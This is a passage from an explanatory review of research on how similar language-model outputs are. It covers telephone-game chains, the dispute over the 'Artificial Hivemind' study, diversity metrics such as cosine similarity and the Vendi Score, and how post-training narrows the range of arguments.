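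However, the participants chose how much to rely on the model. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, which would produce more neutral essays among heavy users even if the model changed nobody's view. People who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without access. The experiment doesn't test source sensitivity or run-to-run variation, because participants made different requests and nobody repeated a request with the same or different material.

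Peer review is closer to writing from a source packet, because the reviewer has a whole paper to assess. One study compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detection tool attributed to a model. The reviews attributed to models criticised scalability about twice as often as the human reviews of the same papers, and criticised clarity less than half as often. This suggests that models apply their own criteria across many different papers, although the reviewers' prompts are unknown. It does not show that models reach the same verdict each time.

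### Passing a text from model to model

Small changes can add up when one model's output becomes the next one's source. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested this with a version of the telephone game. They gave Gemini 3 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that output and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 chains for each text, at temperature 1.

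One text, on how organisations should handle personal data, described three views that people hold: that wider access to data improves services, that it exposes people to misuse, and that limits on collection encourage trust. It also said that every approach involves trade-offs. By the end of many chains, the views had become parts of an analytical framework, such as a set of pillars or principles. "Framework" here means a structure for organising an issue, not a school of therapy.

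| Measure | Original text | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Framework score (1 = views that people hold, 5 = analytical structure) | 1.33 | 3.29 |
| Framework language, per 100 words | 3.39 | 5.91 |
| Instructional language, per 100 words | 1.13 | 3.08 |
| Original views still present, of three | 3.0 | 0.91 |
| Texts that acknowledge trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Advocacy score (1 = balanced, 5 = prescriptive) | 1.04 | 1.88 |

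Another language model assigned the framework and advocacy scores. Ghafouri and Ferrara stress that advocacy stayed low on average, so the chains changed how the text presented the issue more than which side it took. A reader of the later text may learn only that the issue has several components and miss the disagreement that was clear in the original.

Individual chains differed widely around these averages. For scores between 1 and 5 that average 3.29, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, cannot exceed about 1.98, and here it was 1.88. Most chains must therefore have finished near one end of the scale or the other, with perhaps a little over half producing a clear framework and most of the rest producing none. The advocacy scores had a standard deviation of 1.46, which is possible only if some texts scored 5. Because all hundred chains began with the same text, this part of the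 study tests run-to-run variation, which was high, but not source sensitivity.

The model also lost views for the simpler reason that it was asked for the important parts and so shortened the text. In a separate experiment with the same instruction, a news article shrank from 195 words to about 50. Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a view as present only if at least two of its keywords remained, so a view mentioned briefly could be counted as lost.

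In another experiment, the text to be shortened contained four arguments about either housing or controversial speakers at universities. Two come readily to most people's minds, such as the cost of housing, and two are less obvious, such as the effect of sprawl on emissions. The shortened versions kept 25% of the key terms from the familiar arguments and 14% from the less obvious ones. They kept about as much of the arguments for the proposal as of those against it.

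The emissions argument kept 34% of its key terms when it was the only argument in the text, but 14% when it appeared with the other three, which were more familiar. If the same thing happens when a model writes from a source packet, an unusual document could lose its influence when the packet also contains familiar ones. That would resemble the argument collapse study, where most of the human arguments that the models missed had each been made by only one writer.

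The strongest evidence on source sensitivity comes from an experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara, who wrote ten versions of a text claiming that artificial sweeteners help people control their weight. They called the link speculative in the most cautious version and a mathematical fact in the most assertive. The versions initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of certainty. After 100 steps, all ten averaged close to 4.4, with 0.6 points between the highest and the lowest.

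Because the researchers varied the source and repeated each version 100 times, their results allow a rough comparison of source sensitivity with run-to-run variation. Their published test statistic implies that the starting version explained about 14% of the remaining variance in certainty. The other 86% was variation among chains that started from the same version, and even that variation was small, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Both conditions for framework lock therefore hold fairly well here for the tone of a text. All ten versions made the same basic claim, so the results don't show whether the model would also converge on one thesis when its sources support different conclusions.

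In a follow-up survey, people rated the processed versions of both a cautious and an assertive text as more credible than the originals, and the confidence of their tone as more appropriate. But they noticed some of the loss in the text about personal data. Their agreement that it presented multiple perspectives fairly fell from 5.90 to 4.85 on a seven-point scale.

All of these chains used one model and one instruction, and 100 steps is far more than most documents go through. Someone who asks for a single report sees only the first step, where the changes are likely to be much smaller. Repetition also does not always produce convergence. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) studied repeated rephrasing and repeated translation into another language and back in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. Some chains settled into a small set of recurring sentences, while others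 were still producing new ones when the experiment ended. Diversity could rise or fall, depending on the temperature and the starting sentence.

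## How sameness is measured, and the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

Whether thirty essays count as repetitive depends on how similarity is measured. Kim and colleagues had a model compare essays in pairs and judge whether they made the same argument. Thirty essays already form 435 pairs, so this method becomes slow and expensive for large collections, and many researchers calculate similarity from embeddings instead. The best-known result from that approach is the 2025 claim that language models behave like an "Artificial Hivemind". The dispute over this claim is largely about what the similarity scores mean.

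### Cosine similarity

One can picture the list of numbers in an embedding as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely the arrows of two texts agree in direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and the products of their matching numbers add up to 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For a collection of texts, researchers usually average the similarity over all pairs. Some report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

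The similarity score mixes what a text is about with what it claims. Developers train most embedding models for search, to place a document near the queries it might answer. An essay for free buses and an essay against them share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they can score as similar even though they defend opposite theses.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared embedding similarity scores with human judgement. (This Qiu is not the one behind the lock-in hypothesis.) Eight people rated 90 pairs of model responses for similarity of meaning and of form, with three ratings per pair. The rank correlation between embedding similarity and the meaning ratings was 0.417, where 1 means that both order the pairs identically and 0 means that they are unrelated. Matching individual sentences with the same embedding model gave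 a correlation of 0.606 with the meaning ratings. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.140 with the form ratings, too weak to distinguish from chance. One pair scored 0.852 on embedding similarity, but the raters gave it only 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

Ninety pairs is a small sample, so the gap between 0.417 and 0.606 is uncertain. The researchers had also changed the form of some responses while keeping their meaning, which probably weakened the link with the form ratings. Still, a measure that matches human judgements of meaning this loosely is a poor guide to whether two particular essays share a thesis.

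### Semantic entropy

Another approach sorts the answers into groups by meaning. A researcher samples many answers to one prompt and has a model check each pair. If two answers imply each other, they belong in the same group. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups. The simplest version estimates each group's probability from its share of the answers.

If 24 of the council's 30 essays recommended free travel for poorer riders only and 6 recommended it for everyone, the semantic entropy would be 0.72 bits. Rewording an essay would not change that figure. When essays are grouped by thesis and all come from the same source packet, semantic entropy measures the spread of theses on that packet, so it fits the definition of framework lock better than average similarity does.

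Grouping by mutual implication works well for short factual answers, but two long essays almost never imply each other completely, because each contains details that the other lacks. Thirty essays could therefore end up in thirty groups or in one, depending on how strict the rule is. Kim and colleagues' results for supporting arguments depended heavily on the same kind of choice about strictness.

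Semantic entropy also treats every pair of groups as equally far apart. An essay that recommends free travel for poorer riders is close to one that recommends it for poorer riders and students, and far from one that recommends closing the bus network. If the rule puts all three in separate groups, the entropy is the same as for three unrelated proposals.

### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score avoids sharp groups by working from degrees of similarity. It converts a table of pairwise similarities into an effective number of distinct items:

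1. For n texts, fill an n-by-n table K with the similarity of each pair. Every text has a similarity of 1 with itself.
2. Divide the table by n and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These numbers add up to 1 and describe how much of the table each independent pattern of variation accounts for.
3. Treat the eigenvalues as probabilities, take their entropy using natural logarithms, and raise e to that power:

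VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all n texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1. If no two texts have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

If two of three essays have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and the third has a similarity of 0 with both, the similarity matrix has eigenvalues of 1.9, 0.1 and 1. Dividing these by 3 gives 0.633, 0.033 and 0.333. They contribute 0.289, 0.113 and 0.366 to the entropy, which totals 0.769. The score is e to the power 0.769, or 2.16, because the two near-duplicates together count as slightly more than one essay and the third counts as another.

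The Vendi Score is easier to interpret than an average, but it can be no better than the similarities in the table. If the embedding model places essays for and against free buses close together, the score will count them as near-duplicates. The score is also lower for texts that share a topic, even when their ideas are unrelated, and this problem was central to the dispute over the Hivemind.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

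In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how varied models' answers are when a request has no single correct response. They collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations with GPT-4 and selected 100 for their experiments, including requests for a motto, a product description and a metaphor about time. The requests came without documents, so the study concerns only the models' priors.

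The researchers tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Top-p 0.9 means the software draws each token only from the most likely candidates that together make up 90% of the probability.

When a single model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection, mostly responses to different requests, had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, averaged 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two models produced an identical motto for a page about success and wealth, but both were Qwen models from the same developer.

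Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models.

In the study's most memorable example, the researchers asked for a metaphor about time. They reduced the embeddings of the 1,250 answers to two dimensions and plotted them. They reported that the answers formed just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

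Finally, "Artificial Hivemind" tested a sampling method called min-p, which discards any token whose probability falls below a set fraction of the likeliest token's. This allows a much higher temperature without producing nonsense. With a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2, 61.2% of response pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8. The paper concluded that the remedy had to come from changes in training, because users should not have to find the right settings.

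### One river and a long tail

In September 2026 another group of researchers published a re-analysis. They used new answers from 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 models in the original study.

The critics first labelled what each answer compared time to, rather than relying on a plot. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers and 90.2% of the 2,150 original ones. In the original answers, a thief came next at 4.5%, and weaving, supposedly the second cluster, appeared in only 3.3%. The original answers contained 144 different comparisons, or 78 without one model that tended to list many metaphors in a single response. So the answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, not two clusters.

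The plot was misleading partly because it left out much of the variation in the embeddings. In the critics' replication, the first two dimensions accounted for only 25% to 41% of that variation, and several clustering methods applied to the full embeddings found more than two groups. The choice of time as the topic also favoured a finding of sameness. Of the twelve topics on which the critics requested metaphors, time produced the least varied answers within individual models. Jiang and colleagues had acknowledged that dividing the answers into river and weaver metaphors might oversimplify their variety.

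Even with this correction, the models don't look especially inventive. If nine answers in ten mention a river, someone who asks once will very probably get one of those nine, however varied the remaining answers are. But the rare answers matter when choosing a remedy, because a model that sometimes produces rare metaphors may need only a different prompt to produce them more often.

### A stricter baseline

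The critics' more general objection was to the comparison with random pairs. An answer about a new religion and one about doubling the oxygen in the air share neither topic nor vocabulary, so any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. A fairer null baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief.

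The critics estimated this baseline in two ways. For all 50 requests they examined, they grouped the answers by embedding and compared answers from different groups. For 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 label each answer with one core idea, then compared answers with different labels.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | almost none | almost none |
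| Same request, different groups of embeddings | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas by label | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, any ideas (original study, min-p sampling) | not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

Between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs still exceeded that threshold about two to three times as often. The critics accept that this remaining convergence is real, though smaller than the first baseline suggested.

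The ratio of two to three is approximate. Jiang and colleagues describe the 81% and 61.2% as shares of response pairs, but the chart they refer to seems to sort whole requests by their average similarity. If so, the comparison is between averages and individual pairs. The baseline also comes entirely from text written by models. If models share habits of style when they write on the same topic, even texts with different ideas will score as more similar, and the baseline will be too high.

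The same problem affects effective numbers. Suppose that sixteen answers express sixteen different ideas and every pair has a similarity of 0.72, close to the critics' median. Their Vendi Score is only 3.6 out of a maximum of 16. If every similarity rises to 0.8, the score falls to 2.7. Anyone who expected varied answers to score near 16 would take both results as evidence of collapse, although the first set repeats no idea.

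The finding that eight models contributed to the 50 most similar answers also needs reference points. The original study gave only the lower one, a single model. The critics calculated that if the identity of the model made no difference, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to full separation between models than to complete mixing, but nobody knows what number 25 truly varied writers would produce.

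### Sampling and prompting

The critics also rejected the conclusion that only training could help. Min-p's failure would be informative if min-p normally increased diversity, but they cited an earlier re-analysis of its inventors' human evaluations that found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. Even if a sampling method that usually increases diversity had failed here, that would not show that other approaches, such as rewording the request, must also fail.

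To test the effect of rewording the prompt, the critics wrote five alternatives before seeing any results and gave them to the same 15 models on the same twelve topics. One asked for an original metaphor that avoided clichés. Another told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then choose differently. Each of the five produced more diverse answers than the plain request in at least 79.6% of comparisons across topics and diversity measures. One measure estimates how many independent directions the pooled answers spread across, and it more than tripled with the poet prompt, from 13.8 to 44.8.

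The gain in ideas was much smaller. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to about 4, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that nobody could assign to a single idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Much of the measured improvement may therefore come from more unusual language. The critics also did not test whether the reworded prompts improved the metaphors.

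The critics conclude that the published evidence fails to establish the Hivemind, though they do not claim to have shown that it is a myth. Their main objection is that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same requests. "Time is a river" is one of the oldest metaphors, so human writers might have chosen it very often too. The critics tried to collect human answers to three requests from paid online workers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

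### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, had already compared models with people, but using short creativity tests rather than everyday requests. They recruited 114 people online and removed 12 suspected bots, leaving 102. They tested 22 models but used seven for the main comparison, one from each developer, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity.

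In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list creative uses for an object such as a fork or a pair of trousers. In Forward Flow, they begin with a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The researchers embedded each participant's whole list and measured the cosine distance between the lists, so a larger distance means more variety across participants.

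| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Test | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Alternative Uses Test, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Alternative Uses Test, models told to be very creative | 0.576 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 |

People varied more than the models in every comparison, although individual models scored about as well as individual people for originality. The row for one-word answers is the most useful check on the effect of phrasing, because single words leave no room for shared sentence patterns. The gap there is about half that in the full test (0.142 against 0.279), so phrasing could account for a good part of the original difference, but it does not account for all of it.

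Instructions helped only partly. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the distance from 0.459 to 0.576. Even telling them to be bland and unoriginal raised it, to 0.492. Some of a prompt's effect may come from moving models away from their usual way of answering, whatever the prompt asks for.

The human results also seem fairly trustworthy. Wenger and Kenett compared them with data that other researchers had gathered in person before language models were widely available, and found broadly similar variety. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), again reports that models resemble one another far more than people do after controls for the main confounding factors.

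*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people on open-ended requests. Repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, while answers by different people to the same prompts averaged 0.657. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because it sets one model's repeated answers against those of about three separate people, and a person can't answer the same question afresh fifty times. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and it shrinks the gap by more than half, to 0.750 against 0.657. Basque was the only language tested in which the human answers were more similar to each other than the models' answers were.

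These results supply part of what the critics found missing. People's answers to the same requests were less alike than the models' answers, so it is hard to attribute all of the convergence to the shared request. The results don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from ideas and how much from style.

### Similar content in different words

Qiu and colleagues tried to separate the two. They collected at least 30 responses per prompt from each of 18 models, on 279 prompts from the Hivemind dataset, and compared the responses on 25 measures. These covered not only embeddings and matched sentences but also shared word sequences, vocabulary, grammar, length, headings, lists, and the ways in which answers open and close. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated:

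N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between one model's answers to the same prompt, D_inter is the average distance between different models' answers to the same prompt, and D_random is the distance between random pairs of answers from the whole collection. N is 1 if two models' answers are no further apart than one model's own answers, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

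N was 0.905 for embedding similarity, the highest of all 25 measures, and 0.805 for matched sentences. It was only 0.341 for BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, 0.115 for standard openings, and 0.101 for standard closings. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

The 0.905 partly reflects the weak baseline that the critics had objected to, because most random pairs answer different prompts. The distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. Answers from two different models were thus about 74% further apart than answers from the same model, a sizeable difference that looks very small on a scale extending to 0.895. Qiu and colleagues treat N only as a way of ranking the measures.

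Their separation of content from form also complicates the claim that models are becoming more alike over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average embedding distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Test. On the 100 requests from the Hivemind study, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study could not measure whether individual models had become more repetitive.

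Qiu and colleagues examined that question in five families of freely downloadable models, with one release from each year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10.0%, in line with the trend Patel and colleagues found. But the distance between matched sentences rose by 9.6%, so the newer models were more similar in their general content but differed more in the particular points they made. Differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed clearly.

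By contrast, the distance between an individual model's own answers shrank on 17 of the 22 measures that changed clearly. This trend is more relevant to framework lock, which concerns a single model, but it covers style as well as content and comes from fifteen fairly small models whose sizes varied between years.

### From similar texts to a repeated thesis

Two sets of essays can have the same average similarity even if one contains two theses and the other only one, a difference that a count of theses would show. Suppose that two essays on bus fares typically have a similarity of 0.85 if they share a thesis and 0.70 if they don't. If 24 of 30 essays recommend free travel for poorer riders and 6 recommend it for everyone, the average over all 435 pairs is 0.80. Thirty essays that all recommend free travel for poorer riders, but in more varied language, could also average 0.80.

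A similarity score is more useful for comparing sets of texts produced under matched conditions. If one model's essays score as much more alike than another's on the same prompt, at the same length and in the same format, the first model probably repeats itself more, and its essays are the ones to read first. A null baseline of essays that answer the prompt with deliberately different theses would show how much of the similarity comes from the task.

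Source packets make the scores even harder to interpret. Essays written from the same packet quote the same figures and name the same people, which raises their similarity even when their theses differ. In a source swap, which replaces the packet, a locked model would defend the same thesis but quote another city's ridership counts and another union's statement, so its essays would move apart in the embedding space. Similarity scores alone would then suggest that the model had responded to its sources.

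## How training narrows the range of arguments

Pretraining gives a model a prior that favours common arguments but still includes rare ones. A model that predicts the next token scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training text. Suppose 50% of the essays on bus fares in that text argue for free travel for poorer riders, 30% for free travel for everyone and 20% for no change. An ideal predictor would produce essays in the same proportions, so half of its essays would depart from the most common thesis.

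Fully trained assistants still retain some information about how often different answers appeared in their pretraining data. In one experiment in *Verbalized Sampling*, Claude 4 Sonnet listed the US states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. When asked for just one state, however, the model kept giving answers such as California and Texas.

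### How a reward changes the prior

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people choose between pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. To stop it from drifting too far, they usually subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model. Training then tries to maximise:

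average reward − β × KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires r(y) − β ln(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) to be the same for every answer y, where r(y) is the answer's reward. Rearranging gives:

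p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies the formula to the three theses on bus fares, assuming for simplicity that all essays for a thesis earn the same reward.

| Reward for the first thesis | β | First thesis | Second thesis | Third thesis | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | any | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 |
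| 0.2 higher | 0.1 | 88% | 7% | 5% | 0.64 |
| 0.2 higher | 0.05 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.15 |

In the second row, the first thesis's weight is multiplied by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.39, and rises from 0.5 to 3.69. The other two keep their combined weight of 0.5, so the first thesis now has 3.69 out of 4.19, or 88% of the total. Halving β squares the factor to 54.6.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw two conclusions from this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a weak penalty can leave almost all the probability on one answer. If two answers earn the same reward, training doesn't change their relative probabilities, however weak the penalty, so a rare answer that is just as good as a common one remains rare.

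However, the formula does not inherently favor the majority thesis. If the edge of 0.2 went to the thesis that nothing should change, that thesis would rise from 20% to 65% at β = 0.1. An explanation of why models converge on ordinary arguments must therefore include a reason why those arguments receive higher rewards.

The claim that equal rewards change nothing applies to the ideal solution. Real training only approximates that solution and may narrow the answers further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the pursuit of expected reward itself, which the penalty opposes but does not remove. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. It predicts qualitatively that a small β can push a model towards a few valid answers if the model cannot represent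 the ideal spread of them.

### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes that ordinary answers earn more because of typicality bias, the tendency of human raters, and of reward models trained on their choices, to prefer the familiar answer. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they more readily believe text that is easy to process. The paper adds this tendency to the reward:

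r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_old(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, its log-probability under the starting model stands in for familiarity, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Substituting this into the earlier formula shows that the new probability is proportional to:

p_old(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If the answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, so training squares the old probabilities and rescales them. Among equally good theses on bus fares, the most common rises from 50% to 66% and the least common falls from 20% to 11%.

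The exponent applies to individual essays, whereas that arithmetic treated each thesis as a single text. This difference can change which thesis is favoured. Suppose the 50% thesis is spread over ten equally likely essays, at 5% each, and the 30% thesis over only two, at 15% each. After squaring, the ten essays have a combined weight of 0.025 and the two have 0.045, so the less common thesis is now favoured. Typicality bias therefore favours arguments that people make in a standard form, whether or not most people hold them.

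The researchers tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and measured how likely each answer was under two base models. The raters tended to find the likelier answer more helpful. Each standard deviation of difference in likelihood raised the odds that the likelier answer was rated more helpful by 42% with one base model and 47% with the other.

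In four other preference datasets, the base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 54% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not match those pairs for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset. Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, which may explain some of the apparent preference for familiar text.

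The size of the effect on an essay is also unknown, although the data support the direction of the bias much better. The fitted values of α, 0.57 and 0.65, apply to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 500-token essay, the whole-text figure is 500 times the per-token average, so using 0.57 in the formula would greatly exaggerate the narrowing.

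Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias toward conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would preserve their taste for such answers.

### What automatic evaluators reward

HelpSteer covers general requests, so it doesn't show whether familiar arguments score higher on contested questions. Kim and colleagues tested this with six automatic evaluators. Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM are reward models trained on human preferences. MT-Bench and WildBench are procedures in which a language model scores responses. The other two were a language model that scored argument quality on 15 dimensions and a reward model for creative writing.

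The first comparison used 102 debates that contained both shared and unique arguments. The second used 550 pairs of essays, drawn from 140 debates, in which a human writer and a model made the same main argument. Each figure in the table is a share of debates.

| Evaluator | Favoured shared over unique arguments, human essays | Favoured shared over unique arguments, model essays | Favoured the model's wording of the main argument | Favoured the model's full essay |
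|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 84.3% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 67.0% | 66.3% | 77.5% | 100% |
| MT-Bench | 64.3% | 69.4% | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| WildBench | 70.3% | 64.0% | not tested | 89.5% |
| Argument quality | 62.0% | 63.7% | 62.7% | 96.2% |
| Creative writing | 59.3%* | 61.8% | 55.0%* | 50.7%* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The results for the two reward models matter most, because developers use models of this kind to supply r in the formula. Both favoured shared arguments in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of debates. The preference also held among human-written essays, so it cannot be only a preference for model-written text. This appears to be the reward difference needed for training to narrow the range of arguments.

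But the shared arguments may have been better, since several writers may make the same point when it is the strongest one available. Kim and colleagues did not measure the arguments' quality independently of the evaluators. They also report how often each evaluator favoured shared arguments but not by how much, and the formula depends on the size of the gap relative to β. There is also no evidence that the developers of the five models in the study trained them with these evaluators.

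The evaluators' preference for model-written essays is much stronger, but it concerns how each essay developed and expressed its argument, since both essays in a pair made the same main argument. Training on such rewards would reinforce the models' usual way of building a case, such as moving early from support to proposal, without necessarily changing which thesis they defend. Only the creative-writing evaluator showed no clear preference for the models' essays.

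### Models before and after post-training

If post-training narrows the prior, a model should produce less varied text afterwards. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, calculated by raising e to the average entropy per token. The base models typically had two to five times as many plausible next tokens as the post-trained ones. At the very beginning of an answer, the difference could be tenfold, with 12 plausible tokens before post-training and 1.2 after.

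Yang and colleagues then gave a base model a short opening in the style of an assistant, and its branching factor quickly dropped too. They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths it had already learned in pretraining. This would fit a locked model that could have written many different essays on bus fares but writes its standard one. However, the branching factor counts tokens, so a model that always begins with "Sure" has a narrow opening even if its arguments vary.

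*Verbalized Sampling* measures the loss of variety across post-training using the Tulu 3 family, which includes a saved version of the model from each stage. The base model's continuations of poems scored 45.4% on a measure of semantic diversity based on embeddings. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and to 10.8% after training on preference pairs.

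Karouzos and colleagues traced the same loss in more detail across 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarising, mathematics, story writing and contested topics. The Think version reasons step by step before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. The six RL-Zero versions skip the first two training stages and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives changes in percentage points of the base model's semantic diversity.

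| Version | Worked examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses came from supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples and receives no reward. The reward formula and typicality bias therefore cannot directly explain most of the narrowing in Olmo 3 or about 70% of it in Tulu 3. They may contribute indirectly, because models that had already been through post-training wrote the examples for Think, and Think could have picked up any bias towards typical answers by imitating them.

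The RL-Zero results do fit the formula's main lesson. Developers rewarded these versions for results such as correct mathematics and working code, so the training did not favor one short story over another. In story writing, these versions kept about all of the base model's diversity, and a judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct beat the base model in more than 97% of story comparisons but lost 63% of its diversity, so they gained a lot of quality along with the loss.

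Think's step-by-step reasoning did not cause its loss of variety. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but the final answers became no more varied on most of them.

On prompts about contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, one of its steepest losses. But by a separate measure that compares pairs of answers, Think's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while the reverse was true of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions came from real differences of stance or from incoherence. Either way, the large fall in semantic diversity did not mean that every answer defended the same thesis.

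Comparisons with base models have another weakness, which *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) notes in its own comparison. Post-training changes a model's competence as well as its alignment, and researchers often run base models without the chat format. A base model's answers may vary partly because some of them are off topic. Comparing two later training stages avoids much of this problem because both versions follow instructions, so Instruct's loss of 23 points during preference training is among the clearer findings.

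### Model-written data, shared data and caution

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths of Think and Instruct largely to their training examples. Two related models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote all of Think's examples. Instruct began from Think's model after the first stage and continued with about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This second round of imitation restored about 40% of the lost diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

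Training on model-written examples could also explain why models from different companies make the same arguments. If several developers train on answers from the same few models, their own models pick up the same habits. But Karouzos and colleagues studied existing versions of Olmo and did not vary only the number of source models. Instruct's partial recovery may be partly due to retraining in general, and its final diversity was slightly lower than Think's despite the broader examples.

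Models may also agree because they share pretraining data. If every company trains on much the same public text, every base model will learn that moderation is the usual answer to a question about cleanliness. That could determine which argument prevails, but it doesn't explain why the same model's answers become less varied after post-training. The two explanations are compatible, since post-training could sharpen a preference that all the models had already learned in pretraining.

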